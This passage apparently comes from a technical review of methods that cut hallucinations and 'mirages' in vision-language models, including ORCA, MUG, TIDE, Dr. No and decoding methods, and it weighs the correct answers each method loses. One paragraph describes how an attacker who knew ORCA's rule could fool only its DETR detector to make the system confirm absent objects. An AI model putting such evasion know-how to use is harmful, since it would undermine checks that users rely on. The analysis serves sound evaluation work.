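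The table shows that these attacks mostly failed to make ORCA report absent objects. In the random subset, ORCA wrongly confirmed at most 6 of 150 absent objects. But it missed more real objects, 31 to 57 on attacked images compared with 16 to 18 on clean ones. For mPLUG-Owl under Adversarial Illusions, ORCA turned at least 36 correct confirmations into wrong denials, more than twice as many as on clean images.

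Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 20.11 points under attack, but this figure matches their tables only if clean images are included. The average for attacked images alone is about 19.1 points. The gain varies widely by model. mPLUG-Owl gained about 35 points because it was already close to guessing, whereas Qwen-VL-Chat, the strongest of the three, gained less than one point on average under either attack. Adversarial Illusions lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy by 7.9 points when it worked alone and by 13.2 points when it worked with ORCA, and this larger drop removed almost all of ORCA's advantage. In the subset with absent objects that often appear alongside the real ones, ORCA lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy from 79.7% to 77.0%, and at least 11 correct confirmations became wrong.

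Neither attack was designed to get around ORCA. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a more optimised attack is possible, but argue that theirs are demanding tests because they affect several of ORCA's models at once. An attacker who knew ORCA's rules could do better. Under the paper's example rule, ORCA accepts a "yes" from DETR without asking a follow-up question. To make ORCA report an object that isn't there, the attacker would need to fool only DETR, a public model with 42 million parameters. Hiding a real object would be harder, because the attacker would have to make DETR miss it and also keep it out of the caption.

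Simple image filters did not consistently help. When Yu and colleagues compressed the attacked AMBER images as JPEGs, invented objects made up 9.9% of the objects in MiniGPT-4's captions with ORCA and 21.0% without it. For mPLUG-Owl, the share was higher with ORCA (20.7%) than without it (18.5%).

### How MUG uses an edited image

In ordinary multi-agent debate, several models discuss a question and then vote or let another model judge. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* (MUG; Liang, Wei and Zheng, AAAI 2026) adds an edited image to the debate. It borrows from the party game "Who is Undercover?", in which players try to identify the one who has different information.

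MUG starts by choosing an edit that should change the answer. If the question is how many clear glasses are on a table, an image editor might replace one of them with a red cup. The software scores the result by how closely it resembles the original, how much of the original meaning it keeps and how natural it looks, and tries again if the total is too low. The game then has four steps:

1. One agent receives the edited image and becomes the "undercover" agent. The others receive the original.
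2. Each agent argues for an answer based on its own image, with access to the earlier arguments. The undercover agent tries to avoid suspicion while the others try to expose it.
3. Each agent votes for a suspect. It considers contradictions, departures from the consensus, the accuracy of visual details, and vague or defensive language.
4. The agent with the most votes leaves. If it had the edited image, the remaining agents agree on a final answer from the original. Otherwise the game continues until it reaches a time limit or has at most one regular agent left.

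The final stage drops the suspect's answer, but its formula includes the full debate history, so the suspect's arguments can still influence the others.

### What the edited image adds

Liang and colleagues tested MUG with two open models, Qwen2.5VL-7B and InternVL3-14B. They compared it with a single model answering alone and with two forms of ordinary debate, one decided by majority vote and one by a judge. Besides POPE, they used two sets of general questions, MMMU and MMStar, and HallusionBench, which contains misleading images.

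| Base model | Method | MMMU | MMStar | HallusionBench (average) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | Single model | 45.0% | 61.2% | 46.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | Debate with vote | 44.7% | 57.4% | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | Debate with judge | 47.4% | 62.3% | 50.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | MUG | 50.3% | 63.8% | 53.8% | 88.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | Single model | 59.8% | 68.7% | 55.1% | 89.3% |
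| InternVL3-14B | Debate with vote | 55.2% | 62.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | Debate with judge | 60.2% | 68.9% | 56.4% | 89.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | MUG | 60.7% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 90.1% |

MUG scored highest for both models on every test in the table. Its lead over debate with a judge was 1.5 to 3.6 points for Qwen2.5VL-7B but only 0.2 to 1.6 points for the stronger InternVL3-14B. Its much larger leads over debate with a vote, up to 16 points, are partly due to how badly that method did. On POPE's 3,000 questions, Qwen2.5VL-7B got 222 fewer right after a debate and vote than alone. Assuming the agents started from the same answers as the single model, the debate turned at least 8% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

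We can infer less about MUG from the same reasoning, because its accuracy went up. With Qwen2.5VL-7B, MUG answered a net 39 more of the 1,500 MMStar questions correctly, and on POPE it could have changed at most 13% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

Liang and colleagues also ran the game without editing the image. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on MMStar, 3.6 on HallusionBench and 1.1 on MMMU. On the first two tests, MUG then scored the same as debate with a judge, so the edit accounts for its whole advantage over that method. On MMMU, the edit accounts for a little over a third of the advantage. Removing the undercover role lowered accuracy further, by 1.6, 4.5 and 2.7 points. This is good evidence that the edited image helps, at least for Qwen2.5VL-7B, but the reason is unclear. The edit might expose models that hallucinate, or it might prompt every agent to look more closely at details.

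The extra steps add fairly little time. According to the extended version of *Multi-agent Undercover Gaming* (2025), MUG took 3.74 seconds per question, versus 2.35 seconds for ordinary debate, and editing the image accounted for most of the difference.

### The undercover agent need not be hallucinating

The software picks the undercover agent in advance and gives it an edited image, which the agent may describe perfectly. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call undercover agents "those suffering from hallucinations". When the group votes the agent out, it has found the member with different evidence. Only about 5% of undercover agents survived into the later rounds, which is a good result for the game but is not a detection rate for hallucinations.

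An agent that ignores its image may even be the hardest to catch. The paper's example is a logo that looks like Red Bull's but has the words "Red Deer", while the edited copy has the words "Red Bull". The regular agents read their image correctly, vote out the agent with the edited copy and conclude that the logo isn't Red Bull's. If the regular agents had instead recognised the two bulls and assumed the usual name, all the agents would have answered "Red Bull" and none would have looked suspicious.

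A lone correct agent could also be mistaken for the undercover agent. If one regular agent correctly reads "Red Deer" while the other regular agent and the undercover agent both answer "Red Bull", the correct agent departs from the consensus. With three agents, as in the paper's diagrams, voting it out would leave only one regular agent and end the game. The risk is greater because each group in the tests used a single base model, so its members shared the same language prior.

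An orchestrator could probe each agent more directly by showing it both the original and the edited image and checking whether its answer changes. MUG instead compares the answers of different agents, which can't show whether an individual agent used its image.

Debate can turn correct answers into wrong ones. When Liang and colleagues increased the discussion before the vote from one round to two, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 65.9% on HallusionBench and from 50.3% to 48.0% on MMMU. At least 5% of the answers that were correct after one round on HallusionBench, and at least 4.5% on MMMU, were therefore wrong after two. The extended version of the paper gives two examples in which regular agents adopted the undercover agent's wrong conclusion after a long discussion. Questions that need interpretation, such as the time of day in a picture, were more vulnerable than questions about an object's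 colour or presence.

Image editing can also go wrong. The extended version shows edits that were barely visible, failed or left unnatural marks. If an edit fails completely, the undercover agent sees the same evidence as the others, and the group has to vote out an agent whose reading may be sound.

MUG's tests did not include images altered by an attacker. POPE's "adversarial" subset is named for its questions about plausible but absent objects, and its photographs are unaltered. An attacker who altered the original image would probably affect the edited copy too, because the software makes the copy from the original.

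### What agreement is worth

Agreement is useful evidence only if the models don't make the same mistakes, and the earlier studies of voting found that they often do. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) asked six models about 856 chest X-rays and kept each of 12 possible findings only if enough models reported it. Compared with accepting any finding that at least one model reports, this rule can only remove findings, so both the detection rate and the false suppression rate can be calculated from the published recall and precision.

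| Models that must report the finding | Fabrications removed | Correct findings lost | Further fabrications removed per further correct finding lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 55% | 20% | 6.6 |
| 3 of 6 | 84% | 46% | 2.6 |
| 4 of 6 | 98% | 69% | 1.5 |
| 5 of 6 | About 100% | 78% | 0.6 |
| 6 of 6 | About 100% | 83% | About 0 |

Requiring a second model to report a finding is worthwhile, but each further vote removes fewer fabrications per correct finding lost. By the fifth vote, the rule discards more correct findings than fabrications, because correct findings often have little support. Of the findings that were really present, 18% were reported by exactly one model and another 23% by exactly two. A rule that required three votes would discard all of these.

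Wang and Li also weighted the votes by how well each model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. This removed 70% of the fabrications and lost 27% of the correct findings, a better balance than requiring three votes. The weighting still left many errors that the models shared. Five of the six models often invented findings on normal X-rays. The correlation between two models' hallucinations ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, and was highest for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which come from different developers. The models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. They missed a collapsed lung, for example, in 71% of cases. A vote is therefore most likely to discard a correct report when the finding is rare.

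Models can also agree because they ignore the same images. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the probabilities of a model's next word changed:

Visual Sensitivity Index = D(P with the original image ‖ P with the blurred image)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a value near zero means that the blur made almost no difference. When six models' questions were ranked by this index, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.40. The average was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families. If one model ignores the relevant detail in a question, another model is therefore more likely to ignore it too.

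Zhang shows six questions that three models all answered wrongly, each with more than 99% confidence and almost no reaction to the blur. Some models answered that plainly visible objects were absent. If three models are all wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, so a majority vote would approve it. ORCA would also stop checking, because it asks further questions only when the evidence conflicts. Yu and colleagues list confident but wrong agreement between models as a problem for future work.

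A probe that alters the image would flag these six answers, which is the best argument for adding one to a system like ORCA. But it would also flag many correct answers. On POPE, Zhang found that Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of questions in the fifth least affected by the blur, and on none in the fifth most affected. An orchestrator that withheld answers in the least affected fifth would lose between eight and nine correct answers for each wrong one it caught. On MMVP, a test of basic visual details, the model was wrong on 15% of the least affected fifth and 25% of the most affected, so the same filter would have withheld some of its most reliable answers.

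## Support Completion: counting the valid questions a model declines

A developer who has a model's weights can train it to decline invalid images, instead of checking its answers from outside. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models this way. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of invalid images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%, but they also declined 2.6% to 44.3% of the questions they should have answered, an error known as false abstention.

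Models do decline some questions without such training, but often the wrong ones. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions, some of them unanswerable because an object was hidden from view. No model scored above 55% on both the share of unanswerable questions it declined and the share of its refusals that were justified.

### Why ordinary training permits mirages

In ordinary training, a model's loss falls as it gives more probability to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model can ignore images and still come close to the lowest possible loss when the question largely determines the answer. Suppose the answer to "Is a lung collapsed?" is "no" for 95% of the X-rays in a training set. A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.20. A model that reads every X-ray correctly and with certainty has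 a loss of 0, and one that always gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Adding more questions of the same kind would not widen the gap between the model that ignores the X-ray and the one that reads it perfectly. The proof shows that a model with a low loss may still ignore images, but it doesn't show that training produces such a model.

Real questions vary by subject in how close they come to this case. Supplying the image raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on the medical exam questions in MedXpertQA-MM, but by 77.3 points on the scanned documents in DocVQA. For 46.1% of questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all five had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 69.9% of the multiple-choice questions, more than the actual 61.0%. On open-ended questions,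 where lucky guesses are rare, the figure was 17.5%.

The second formal result concerns missing and mismatched images, which ordinary training data do not contain. The loss is therefore the same however the model behaves on them, but the model must still output something. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = sum over images of p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

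If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers as if it had received that kind. People tend to photograph and ask about noteworthy things, which may be why invented medical findings lean towards disease. This explanation assumes that the model averages over possible images. The proof shows only that ordinary training leaves this behaviour unconstrained.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports that claim. Further training on valid images alone raised the model's mirage rate on invalid images from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images to the training data, with refusal as the correct response, made the model decline every blank test image, but it still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images. Such a model would pass a blank-image probe yet rarely detect a misrouted scan.

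### Adding the missing cases to training

The training method, called TIDE, has two stages. The second, support completion, does most of the work. In statistics, the support of a dataset is the range of inputs that can occur in it, and this stage extends the range to include invalid images. The model sees each of 3,000 training questions four times, once with the valid image and once with each of these:

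- a blank image, which is entirely black
- an in-domain wrong image, which is a real image of the same general kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray
- an out-of-domain wrong image, such as a scanned invoice in place of the X-ray

The target is the correct answer for the valid image and, for the other three, a sentence that declines to answer and gives the reason. An altered-image probe makes the same substitutions after training. Ahmed and colleagues checked whether any of the in-domain wrong images could be used to answer the question, and found only two plausible cases among the 3,000.

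The first stage trains only the part of the model that passes visual information to the language model. It learns to match each question to the right set of images out of five, without using the answers. The resulting match score can also drive an optional gate at inference, which blocks a question if the score is too low. The researchers set the gate to let through 95% of valid questions. They compared these versions of each model:

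| Label | Training | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| E0, or base | None beyond the released model | No |
| E1, or gated | First stage only | Yes |
| E2, the full method | First stage, then support completion | No |
| E3 | Support completion, then first stage | No |

Ahmed and colleagues also prove that a certain contrast between right and wrong images rules out models that ignore the image, but the first stage uses a different contrast that the proof does not cover. When they trained a model on the contrast in the proof, its mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%, by a stricter judge. The first stage on its own raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The success of E2 therefore supports showing models invalid images rather than using the contrast.

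### Fewer mirages and more refusals

The main test has 1,000 questions, each with a valid image and the three kinds of invalid image. An AI judge read a caption of the image and counted a mirage if the model answered as though an invalid image supported the question. The table shows E2 for the three models that the researchers trained more than once, changing only the random seed.

| Model | Seed | Mirage rate, base → E2 | False abstention, E2 | Accuracy on valid images, base → E2 |
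|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 45.0% → 14.4% | 3.5% | 47.0% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | 45.0% → 5.5% | 23.8% | 47.0% → 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 45.0% → 5.8% | 25.0% | 47.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 45.0% → 12.1% | 7.1% | 47.0% → 51.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0 | 70.7% → 13.5% | 6.2% | 52.9% → 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 | 70.7% → 2.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% → 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 60.3% → 13.4% | 5.2% | 49.8% → 52.0% |
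| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 60.3% → 5.4% | 22.3% | 49.8% → 45.3% |

The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid questions. InternVL3-8B's second run lost at least 32% of the base model's correct answers. A study that published one run per model could report that the same method declines 4% or 25% of valid questions, depending on which run it happened to publish. The one run with the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a mirage rate of 10.1% and declined only 4.6% of valid questions.

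The mirage rates are probably too high. When people labelled 420 of the responses, weighted to match the full set, they found mirages in 24.6%, compared with the judge's 39.0%.

The method works best on blank images and worst on in-domain ones. Averaged over Qwen2.5-VL-7B's four runs, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for blank images, from 23.7% to 3.5% for out-of-domain images, and from 37.5% to 24.4% for in-domain images. In one run, the model produced mirages for 1.8% of the in-domain images that least resembled the valid image and 37.5% of those that most resembled it. When a hospital misroutes a chest X-ray, the image that arrives in its place is probably another chest X-ray, so the method may be weakest on the most common error in practice.

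False abstention is also more common with medical images. In a preliminary study with 39 questions per subject, pathology and radiology had the highest rates of both in-domain mirages and wrongly declined questions. A model that can't tell two scans apart will make both errors. When Ahmed and colleagues left pathology out of the training data, the model declined about 59% of valid pathology questions.

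### Which refusals cost a correct answer

In several runs, accuracy stayed level or rose despite the refusals, because the training also taught the models to answer valid questions better. This gain hides some of the loss from refusals. On a development set of 500 questions, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on valid and blank images declined no valid questions and answered 59.0% correctly. The version trained on all four kinds of image declined 22.2% and answered 51.8% correctly. By learning to decline wrong images, the second version therefore lost at least 12% of the first version's correct answers.

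A second experiment separates the effect of the refusals from that of the rest of the training. Both of TIDE's refusal sentences start with the same token, so subtracting a constant from that token's score makes the model less likely to decline and barely changes its other answers. The table shows E2 for one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the development set.

| Setting | False abstention | Mirage rate | Accuracy on valid images |
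|---|---|---|---|
| E2 as trained | 29.2% | 6.0% | 45.4% |
| Less ready to decline | At most 20% | 7.7% | 50.0% |
| Still less ready | At most 10% | 10.3% | 54.0% |
| Least ready | At most 5% | 12.1% | 55.4% |
| Base model | 1.6% | 44.7% | 55.2% |

Correct answers rise from 227 at the strictest of these E2 settings to 277 at the mildest. The strictest setting therefore suppresses 50 of 277 correct answers, a false suppression rate of 18%. The mildest setting gets about 60% of the questions that it answers and the strictest declines wrong, so the number of refusals here overstates the number of correct answers lost.

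Whether the strict setting is worthwhile depends on how often images are invalid. The test has three invalid images for every valid one, a ratio no hospital would have. If 1% of 10,000 images were invalid, the strict setting would prevent about 6 more mirages than the mild one and lose about 990 more correct answers. Compared with the base model, the mild setting would prevent about 33 mirages with no net loss of correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues chose the constants using the same questions they tested on, but the results were similar when they chose them on one half of the questions and tested on the other.

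### Transfer to new questions, and losses that refusals do not show

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5-VL-7B models, without training them further, on MMStar, whose developers chose questions that need their images. Ahmed's team made invalid images for it and kept the 1,028 questions that passed automatic validity checks.

| Version | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
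|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.0% | 0.7% | 56.3% |
| Support completion only | 7.3% | 0.4% | 58.8% |
| E1, gated | 3.2% | 9.8% | 42.1% |
| E2 | 5.2% | 2.7% | 56.7% |

E2 did well on MMStar, removing most mirages while declining almost no valid questions. But these results are for seed 0, which declined the fewest valid questions on the main test. The other seeds might decline more on MMStar too.

The gated version lost 14.2 points of accuracy, but its refusals account for only 3 of them. The same model scored 45.1% without the gate and 42.1% with it. The gate blocked 94 valid questions, and the 3-point drop means that the model would have answered about 31 of them correctly. The other 11.2 points were lost earlier, because the first stage of training made the model's answers worse.

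The same problem appeared on HallusionBench, which pairs original images with edited ones that change the correct answer. On questions with an image, the base model abstained 0.1% of the time, E2 4.0% and the gated version 8.2%. E2's abstention rate understates how many correct answers it loses, because when the models did give a yes or no, E2 was right only 65.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the base model.

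Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the main loss was in accuracy on answered questions, not coverage (the share of questions answered), and their figures support this. Accuracy over all the image questions fell from 67.1% for the base model to 62.0% for E2. Dividing these figures by each model's accuracy on its yes-or-no answers shows that the base model gave a usable yes or no to about 94% of the questions and E2 to about 95%, so the drop came from wrong answers. E2 declined more often, but the base model more often wrote a long reply without a clear answer. After support completion, models said "yes" to 55% to 67% of image questions, compared with 30% for the base model and a correct share of 43%. E2 lost accuracy mainly on the edited images.

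This finding depends on how the answers are scored. The figures above come from a fixed rule that looks for "yes" or "no". The test's official grading by GPT-4 does not confirm the loss, with E2 scoring 56.7% and the base model 56.2%. But those scores cover all 1,129 questions, including 178 asked without an image, for which the official rules count a refusal as correct. E2 declined 80 of those 178, which could have offset a loss on the questions with images.

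Both scoring methods show a clear loss for the gated version. By the fixed rule, its accuracy on the whole test was 9.3 points below the base model's, and the gate's refusals account for only 2.1 of those points. Counting only refusals would miss more than three quarters of the loss, so developers should also compare the answers a model gives before and after a change.

### Training compared with checks from outside

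The researchers also tested eight existing detectors on the unchanged Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These detectors can only discard answers, so the drop in accuracy gives their false suppression rate exactly. Prompts and training can also correct answers, so for them the drop gives only a minimum for that rate. The table uses the development set and the run of E2 with the most refusals.

| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy | Correct answers lost |
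|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% | – |
| SigLIP, a separate encoder that scores how well image and question match | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% | 30% |
| HALP, a classifier on the model's activations | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% | 27% |
| VASE, a measure of uncertainty under perturbation | 23.0% | 23.6% | 46.2% | 16% |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure of the evidence | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% | At least 26% |
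| Asking first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% | At least 56% |
| E2 | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% | At least 18% |

SigLIP matched E2's mirage rate with slightly fewer refusals but gave fewer correct answers. When the researchers loosened both so that they declined at most 10% of valid questions, the mirage rates were again similar (10.0% for SigLIP and 10.3% for E2), but accuracy was 48.0% for SigLIP and 54.0% for E2. SigLIP does worse when paired with models that produce more mirages, because every invalid image it lets through reaches the unchanged model. With false abstention held equal on the main test, E2 had the lower mirage rate in 9 of 13 comparisons and SigLIP in one.

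Unlike MARCUS, none of the eight detectors compares a model's answers with and without the image. The closest test used Ben-Levi and colleagues' classifiers, which compare the model's activations instead. With these classifiers, the mirage rate was 13.1% by the stricter judge, and the model declined 26.8% of valid questions. With support completion alone, the mirage rate was 6.4%, the model declined 22.2% of valid questions, and accuracy was 11 points higher.

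Comparing the exact wording of answers would have been a poor alternative. When Ahmed and colleagues swapped in a wrong image from the same domain, the base model's reply changed for 87% of questions, but almost never to a refusal. A filter that flagged only identical replies would have passed all of those changed answers.

Adding SigLIP as an outside check to E2, which was already trained to decline, lowered the mirage rate from 6.0% to 3.9% but raised false abstention from 29.2% to 43.8%. An orchestrator that combines the two methods may therefore lose many more correct answers than it would with either alone.

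### Steering a model towards abstention

A developer can also adjust a model's internal activations without changing its weights. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 made unanswerable, for example by swapping the image, to LLaVA-1.6, an older open model with 7 billion parameters. They then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and others that were more active when it answered correctly.

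Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. As the model reads the prompt, Dr. No shifts the activations by:

g × α × (sum of three abstention directions − sum of three answering directions)

The number α sets the overall strength. The gate g, between 0 and 1, is larger when the abstention features are already active, so that the method interferes less with answerable questions.

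The gate limits the loss of correct answers but does not prevent it. The table gives results on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with an "unanswerable" option.

| Method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | – |
| Dr. No, α = 1 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 5% |
| Dr. No, α = 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% | 16% |
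| Dr. No, α = 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 21% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 12% |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 30.4% | 48.5% | 19% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 84% |

Hasanov and colleagues chose a strength of 5 because it gave the highest harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 38.7% compared with 35.2% for the unchanged model. At that strength, Dr. No did better on both kinds of question than asking the model to check its own answer. The autoencoder contributed little, since steering without it reached a harmonic mean of 38.2%. A second model, Qwen3.5-2B, declined 50.9% of unanswerable questions with steering, up from 12.6%, but lost at least a quarter of its correct answers.

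The results also depend on why a question is unanswerable. The MM-UPD test pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model scores only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second. When the image did not fit the question, steering raised LLaVA-1.6's score from 53.4% to 57.6% and lowered accuracy on the solvable questions by only 1.2 points. When the correct option was missing from the list, steering scored 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for simply rejecting answers the model gave a low probability. But that simpler method cut accuracy on the solvable questions from 81.1% to 61.6%, losing at least 24% of the correct answers.

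Dr. No added about 1% to the running time in a small test, far less than repeating a query would. But it requires access to the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder trained for that model.

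## Fewer false claims by saying less: a reassessment of mitigation methods

Refusal counts don't capture the real objects a model leaves out of a description without declining to answer. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods for reducing hallucinations work partly by making models say less. In most cases where a method reduced hallucinations, the model also mentioned fewer real objects, though the size of the drop varied widely.

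### Counting what a caption leaves out

CHAIR, a common test of image captions, compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the photograph. It has two hallucination scores, and Fazli and colleagues paired them with object recall:

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

CHAIR-i = mentions of invented objects ÷ mentions of all objects

Object recall = real objects mentioned ÷ all real objects on the list

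Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a ball, a bench, a tree and a bicycle.

| Caption | CHAIR-i | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog chases a ball past a bench and a tree while a cat watches" | 20% | 80% |
| "A dog chases a ball" | 0% | 40% |

The second caption has a perfect hallucination score, but the model did not read the photograph any better. It kept only the two most obvious objects and dropped one invented object and two real ones.

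AMBER, the test that the Hydra study used, measures coverage, its equivalent of object recall, as well as hallucination rate. MMStar tests for a different kind of damage, using 1,500 multiple-choice questions in six categories, from general perception to mathematics. A method that improves a model's use of images should at least not lower its accuracy on these questions.

Fazli and colleagues use the term "risk suppression" for "reducing unsupported visual claims by reducing visual commitment" rather than by improving grounding. The term describes a pattern in the scores, and they do not claim that it explains how each method works.

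### Six methods and the objects they cost

All six methods change how a single model generates text. VCD (visual contrastive decoding) and M3ID subtract predictions made from weaker visual information. AGLA adds predictions from a masked copy of the image, and CAAC adjusts the model's attention to the image. CEI and AFTER change the model's internal activations. Two members of the team helped develop CAAC and CEI, so the criticism covers their own work.

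The researchers tested the methods on 7-billion-parameter versions of three older open models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. CHAIR-s fell in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and object recall fell in nine of those 10. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell in nine combinations, and coverage fell in eight of those nine.

The table shows the 10 combinations in which CHAIR-s fell. The last column is an estimate based on recall and CHAIR-i, assuming that captions repeat real and invented objects equally often.

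| Model | Method | CHAIR-s | Object recall | Real objects lost | Invented objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | AFTER | 46.6% → 39.6% | 79.6% → 76.5% | 4% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CAAC | 46.6% → 38.2% | 79.6% → 74.4% | 7% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CEI | 46.6% → 31.0% | 79.6% → 68.6% | 14% | 48% |
| InstructBLIP | CAAC | 50.8% → 38.6% | 75.7% → 72.8% | 4% | 33% |
| InstructBLIP | AFTER | 50.8% → 30.6% | 75.7% → 69.4% | 8% | 60% |
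| InstructBLIP | CEI | 50.8% → 30.4% | 75.7% → 69.2% | 9% | 58% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CAAC | 33.0% → 30.0% | 64.7% → 64.8% | None | 5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CEI | 33.0% → 30.6% | 64.7% → 64.5% | Under 1% | None (8% more) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | AFTER | 33.0% → 25.8% | 64.7% → 62.9% | 3% | Under 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | AGLA | 33.0% → 29.6% | 64.7% → 59.4% | 8% | 18% |

The captions contain far more real objects than invented ones, so removing a small percentage of the real objects can take out more objects than removing a large percentage of the invented ones. For every 100 real objects in the photographs, CEI made LLaVA-1.5 drop about 11 real and 7 invented objects from its captions. AFTER made InstructBLIP drop about 6 real and 9 invented objects, a tradeoff many users would accept.

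A method that dropped objects at random would remove the same share of real and invented objects. In eight of the 10 rows, the method removed a clearly larger share of the invented ones, so it was at least partly selective. But a model can be selective without reading the image any more accurately, by leaving out the objects it is least confident about. Comparing the methods with the unchanged model, instructed to mention only the objects it is sure of, would help distinguish caution from better grounding. The study has no such comparison, so it shows what share of real objects the methods remove, but not that the methods only make models more cautious.

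Fazli and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIR-s and recall for LLaVA-NeXT. It is based on seven points (the unchanged model and the six methods) and falls to 0.47 when VCD is excluded.

VCD and M3ID instead raised CHAIR-s on all three models. With VCD, LLaVA-NeXT mentioned more real objects (recall rose from 64.7% to 69.9%) but also put invented objects in more of its captions (up from 33.0% to 42.6%). With M3ID, InstructBLIP put invented objects in more captions and mentioned fewer real ones.

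Caption length is a poor measure of recall. AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's captions from an average of 173 tokens to 216, but the captions mentioned fewer real objects.

Some methods reduced hallucination on AMBER with little or no loss of coverage. CAAC lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 23.0%, while coverage fell only from 48.7% to 48.3%. AFTER improved both scores for the same model, but it had learned its adjustments from AMBER data, and it lowered the model's recall on CHAIR.

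### Effects on MMStar that change sign

The table shows the change in overall MMStar accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| M3ID | −0.1 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| CAAC | −0.1 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| CEI | +0.1 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| AGLA | −0.7 | −1.5 | +1.8 |
| AFTER | −0.5 | −0.4 | +1.1 |

No method raised accuracy on more than one model. VCD gave the best result for LLaVA-NeXT and nearly the worst for InstructBLIP, while AGLA did the reverse. Results varied even more by category. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 6.4 points in mathematics but lowered it by 10.4 points in science and technology.

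Many of these differences could be due to chance. The unchanged models scored only 32% to 34%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%, and each category has just 250 questions. The results are more consistent for fine-grained perception, which requires noticing small details. Accuracy there fell in 14 of the 18 combinations.

### How far this applies to orchestrators

The six methods change a model's decoding, attention or activations. None of them is an orchestrator that withholds a finished answer because it matched the answer to a probe. The tests also used small, older models with default settings. The percentages above are therefore weak evidence of how many correct answers a system like MARCUS loses.

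The need for a paired measure also applies to orchestrators, perhaps more strongly. A decoding method can make a model mention real objects it had overlooked, as VCD did with LLaVA-NeXT, but an orchestrator that only deletes claims can't raise recall. The available evidence on orchestrators fits this. Hydra's captions lost 17% to 20% of the real objects on AMBER, whereas none of the six methods here lost more than 6% on the same test, although the models and the number of images differed.

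A text-only system comes closer to an orchestrator's checks. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to decline when the evidence is insufficient with an external gate. The gate calculates a support deficit from three scores between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

A is the agreement among three answers to the same question, P is the stability of the answer when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The system declines to answer if the model declines or if S exceeds 0.55. It needs about 22 calls per question.

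Hintsanen tested it on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, of which only 10 were answerable. With either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, the combined system never answered a question it should have declined, but it declined one of the 10 answerable ones. With so few answerable questions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Its 98% overall accuracy makes the problem look smaller, because declining every question would have scored 80%.

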